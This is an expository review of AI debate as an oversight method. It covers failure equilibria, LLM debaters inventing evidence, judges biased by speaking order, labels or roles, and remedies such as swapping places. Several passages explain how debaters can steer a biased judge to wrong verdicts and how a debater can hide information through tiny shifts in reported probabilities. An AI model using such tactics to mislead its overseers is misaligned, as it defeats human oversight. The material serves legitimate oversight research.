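Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, model a different kind of debate, in which debaters can make any claim without penalty. Two debaters argue for opposite answers and care only about the verdict. The judge combines her own information with their messages as well as anyone could, but no message can be conclusive. They prove that competition alone does not guarantee any improvement on what the judge already knew. If she would have been wrong 40 per cent of the time without a debate, there is an equilibrium in which she is wrong just as often after one.

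This equilibrium exists because a debater can make the same speeches, and gets the same reward for winning, whether its answer is true or false. A pair of strategies that is an equilibrium when the answer is yes is therefore also one when the answer is no, and the judge learns nothing from speeches that would be the same either way. Verifiable evidence breaks this symmetry. For example, a furnace seller with a score of 5 can show a certificate that a seller with a score of 2 cannot.

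The theorem concerns the worst equilibrium. Chen and colleagues accept that other equilibria can be informative, and they cite experiments in which competitive debate helped. So it would be wrong to conclude that zero-sum debate in costless messages never helps. The model also leaves out penalties for lying. In the 2018 proposal, the judge was to vote against any debater caught in a lie. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) relaxed that rule in its debates between people, but let the debaters quote evidence.

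Chen and colleagues also had language models debate whether answers written by GPT-4 contained errors. In one pairing, GPT-4o mini debated Llama 3.1 70B and also served as the judge. On a 100-point measure that mainly rewards finding errors, competitive debate scored 62.1, GPT-4o mini alone scored 81.0, and a cooperative form of debate scored 83.5. The competitive debaters often invented evidence or overstated their claims. An ideal judge would have ignored such claims and done no worse than GPT-4o mini did alone, but this judge scored 18.9 points lower. These models are weak by current standards, so the size of the drop may not carry over to newer ones.

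Debate also seems to help less when the debaters have nothing to reveal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which debate significantly outperformed asking a weak model judge directly only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

### A judge who neglects selection

In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, Sornwanee (2026) assumes that debaters know the right answer and can always find some evidence for whatever they claim. The debaters take turns committing to one of two possible answers. If they all agree, the judge must accept their answer. Otherwise, each presents one item of evidence per round, and she chooses the answer with the higher score. An item adds 1 to the score of a false answer and 1 + λ to the score of the true one. The judge is selection-naive. Each debater wants her to choose its answer,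 and also cares very slightly whether she is right.

Suppose λ is 0.05 and the judge starts 90 per cent sure of the wrong answer. If two debaters disagree, the one with the right answer gains 0.05 on its opponent every round and overcomes her prior leaning after 44 rounds. A debater who names the wrong answer can therefore expect to lose, so both name the right one, even if they would slightly prefer her to be wrong.

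Three debaters with that preference all name the wrong answer. An answer with two supporters gets almost twice as much evidence as an answer with one, which matters far more than the 0.05. Each debater therefore mainly wants to be in the majority, and their slight preference decides which answer the majority supports. Sornwanee proves that the same contrast holds between any even and any odd number of debaters if λ and the preference are small enough. If the evidence slightly favours the false answer and the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be right, an odd number of debaters leads to the true answer and an even number to the false one.

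In this model, two debaters lead the judge to the truth only if she finds evidence for the true answer slightly more convincing, hears enough rounds and gives both debaters' items equal weight. The model has no weight for who presents an item, but adding one shows why the last condition matters. If she multiplies one debater's items by 1.1, that debater gains on its opponent even when arguing for the wrong answer, because 1.1 is larger than the 1.05 advantage of evidence for the true answer. Two debaters who slightly prefer her to be wrong then lead her to the wrong answer, whichever of them she favours. Extra rounds would reduce the effect of a prior leaning, but they increase the favoured debater's lead.

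### A judge who answers one small question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that leaves the judge much less to weigh. Alice defends a claim by breaking it into smaller claims, which combine by a rule everyone accepted in advance. If Bob shows that the result is too sensitive to errors in the smaller claims, Alice loses. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities calculated from the rule, and she must defend it in the same way. After a fixed number of levels, the judge answers one small question, and Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

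In their example, a claim counts as established if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of them do, when most do not. She must then be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counted as support, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding a false one if he picks from her supporting papers at random. If she had claimed only 50 supporting papers out of 99, a single false one could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol therefore makes her lose if she relies on such a fragile argument.

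After three levels like this, a false claim has at least a 1 in 64 chance of leading to a false final answer, so Bob would need 191 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. That is a lot, but checking everything would take almost a million questions if Alice split every claim into 99 parts. Bob also does not need to know which part is false, which matters because a dishonest debater may hide an error in an argument too complicated for its opponent to find it.

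Li and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that each debater does best by following the protocol honestly whatever the other does. The proof requires that Alice can break down the claim without making the result too sensitive to a few errors. They also prove that no protocol that can use human judgment only by asking questions can do substantially better on such problems.

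The judge never compares two speeches, so there is little for a presenter weight to change. But she must tell whether a breakdown is valid, which in the example means noticing if Alice has left unfavourable papers off the list. She must also answer the final question correctly. Because a false claim may be exposed in only one run out of 64, a single loss must be enough to reject Alice's claim. If the judge distrusted whoever was defending and wrongly rejected 1 per cent of true final answers, an honest Alice would have about an 85 per cent chance of losing at least one of 191 independent runs.

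Even when the verdict is correct, debaters have some influence over what else the judge learns. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) note in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In an earlier protocol with cross-examination, a debater can pass on information about an unrelated hidden question by changing the probabilities it reports by amounts too small to make it lose. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

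### How a judge can favour one of two copies

Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both debaters, so that neither is much stronger than the other. This also removes one good reason to trust one debater more, since any general doubt about the model's reliability applies equally to both. But a judge can still treat the two copies differently if one speaks first or if they have different labels, roles or writing styles.

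Speaking order can matter even if the judge doesn't know who presented what. In the harder version of the digit experiment, the honest program won 81.5 per cent of the time when it moved second and 67.4 per cent when it moved first. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the second speaker is never worse off than the first. They suggest testing a debate by reversing the order. If the debaters' payoffs change a lot, the debate is probably not leading to the truth. Passing the test does not prove that a debate is leading to the truth, because in the example with ten weak items and two strong ones, the order makes no difference and the judge is still wrong. With human judges, the first speaker may have the advantage instead, because early statements can anchor their views.

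Labels include the names in a transcript and any description of the debaters in the judge's instructions. Chae and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model judge might favour a debater described as a copy of itself, even if both debaters are copies of it.

A judge's bias towards an assigned role may be harder to deal with. A judge might trust a critic more than a defender, as people sometimes do. If the critic always argues that an answer is wrong, this extra trust affects every verdict in the same way as a greater readiness to believe evidence against the answer. Researchers could tell the two apart only by having the critic sometimes argue that the answer is right.

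Different instructions can also lead one of two copies to write at greater length or sound more confident than the other. The detective-story debates suggest that such differences can change verdicts.

### Hiding names and swapping places

Hiding the debaters' identities removes bias that depends on knowing who they are. It doesn't remove bias from speaking order or style, and a judge may be able to guess a debater's role from its arguments. The names of two copies of one model carry no information about reliability, so the judge loses nothing useful when they are hidden. If the debaters were different models with different records, hiding their names might deprive the judge of useful information.

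Another remedy is to hold the debate twice, with the debaters swapping places but keeping their answers, and average the results. Irving and colleagues propose something similar to deal with speaking order, except that the judge compares the debaters' performance across both debates. How well averaging works depends on how the judge combines evidence.

The simplest case is a judge who adds up the evidence. In the six-item example, B should win by 6 points to 5. Suppose the judge doubles the weight of whoever speaks first. The table shows her totals, where positive numbers favour A.

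| | Shared evidence | Separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A speaks first | +4 | +5 |
| B speaks first | −7 | −2 |
| Average | −1.5 | +1.5 |

With shared evidence, the average has the right sign for any presenter weight w, because it equals (1 + w)/2 times the total an impartial judge would reach. With separate evidence, an impartial judge would also have found for A, because A hides the −3. Swapping places corrects the judge's bias but does not reveal the item A hid.

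The judge must also report how strongly the evidence favours each side. If she only named a winner, A would win one debate and B the other, leaving a tie. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several judges as one response to belief bias, but this would not solve the problem if the judges shared the bias. If each judge independently had a 60 per cent chance of wrongly choosing the first speaker, a panel of nine would do so 73 per cent of the time.

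Swapping places works less well for a judge who averages evidence, as in Cao and Sun's model. In the uniform example, a judge who gives the favoured debater a share of 0.9 reaches 0.75 in one debate and 0.25 in the other. These average to the correct answer, 0.5, but only because the evidence is symmetric around the truth.

In the example where a fifth of the studies estimate an effect at 9 and the rest at 4, the true value is 5. The following figures are calculated from the balance equation and do not come from an experiment.

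| Share for the favoured debater | Verdict if she favours the upward debater | Verdict if she favours the downward debater | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5.36 | 4.71 | 5.04 |
| 0.8 | 6.50 | 4.29 | 5.40 |
| 0.9 | 7.46 | 4.14 | 5.80 |

Swapping removes most of the error from a mild bias, but at a share of 0.8 the average is still 0.40 too high. The bias can raise the verdict by up to 4 but lower it by at most 1, so the two errors do not cancel.

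A better average would weight each verdict by the total weight of the studies behind it. With a share of 0.8 for the upward debater, the disclosed studies carry 32 per cent of the weight of all the studies. With a share of 0.2, they carry 68 per cent, because the more numerous 4s now count for more. Averaging 6.50 and 4.29 in those proportions gives exactly 5. But anyone who knew the weights well enough to do this could also correct each verdict directly.

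### Shared evidence and known answers

Two copies of a model can easily read the same documents, so there is seldom a reason to give them separate evidence. Sharing the evidence also makes equal weights the right ones. With equal weights, an averaging judge reaches the verdict it would reach after seeing all the evidence, however lopsided that evidence is, as long as both debaters have enough turns to show what matters. Designers therefore only need to find out how far the judge departs from equal weights.

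Designers could estimate the presenter weight, w, from debates on questions with known answers, holding each debate in both orders. For a judge who adds, the gap between the two totals equals w − 1 times all the evidence that both sides show. In the six-item example with shared evidence, the totals are +4 and −7, a gap of 11. The two sides show 11 points of evidence between them, so w is 2. The judge would then score each item separately, and the designers would halve the first speaker's scores before combining them with the second speaker's.

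The estimate is useful only if the judge has the same bias on questions whose answers nobody knows. Those questions are likely to be harder, and a judge who finds the arguments difficult to follow may rely more on who is making them. The bias may also vary from item to item, as it did when Popov changed the filenames on his documents. One average weight would then overcorrect some items and undercorrect others. For an averaging judge, the designers would also have to know how the evidence is distributed, since different combinations of weights and evidence can produce the same verdict.

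A judge can avoid weighing the debaters' evidence by committing to a rule for choosing the winner. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, describe a politician who wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage tend to help or harm productivity. Two economists with opposite aims know all the past cases, 32 of which support one side and 8 the other. The politician has time to check only a few. She can announce in advance a random ranking of all the cases and choose whichever economist presents the higher-ranked one. She is right 80 per cent of the time, because that is the chance that the top-ranked case is one of the 32.

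She can do much better by asking each economist for a set of four cases and ranking the possible sets instead. The stronger side can form 35,960 sets and the weaker side only 70, which reduces the chance of error to about 0.2 per cent. The ranking does not depend on who presents a set, so a presenter weight has no effect as long as she follows the rule. But the rule measures only how many arguments each side has. In the six-item example both sides have three, so the ranking would pick the winner at random.
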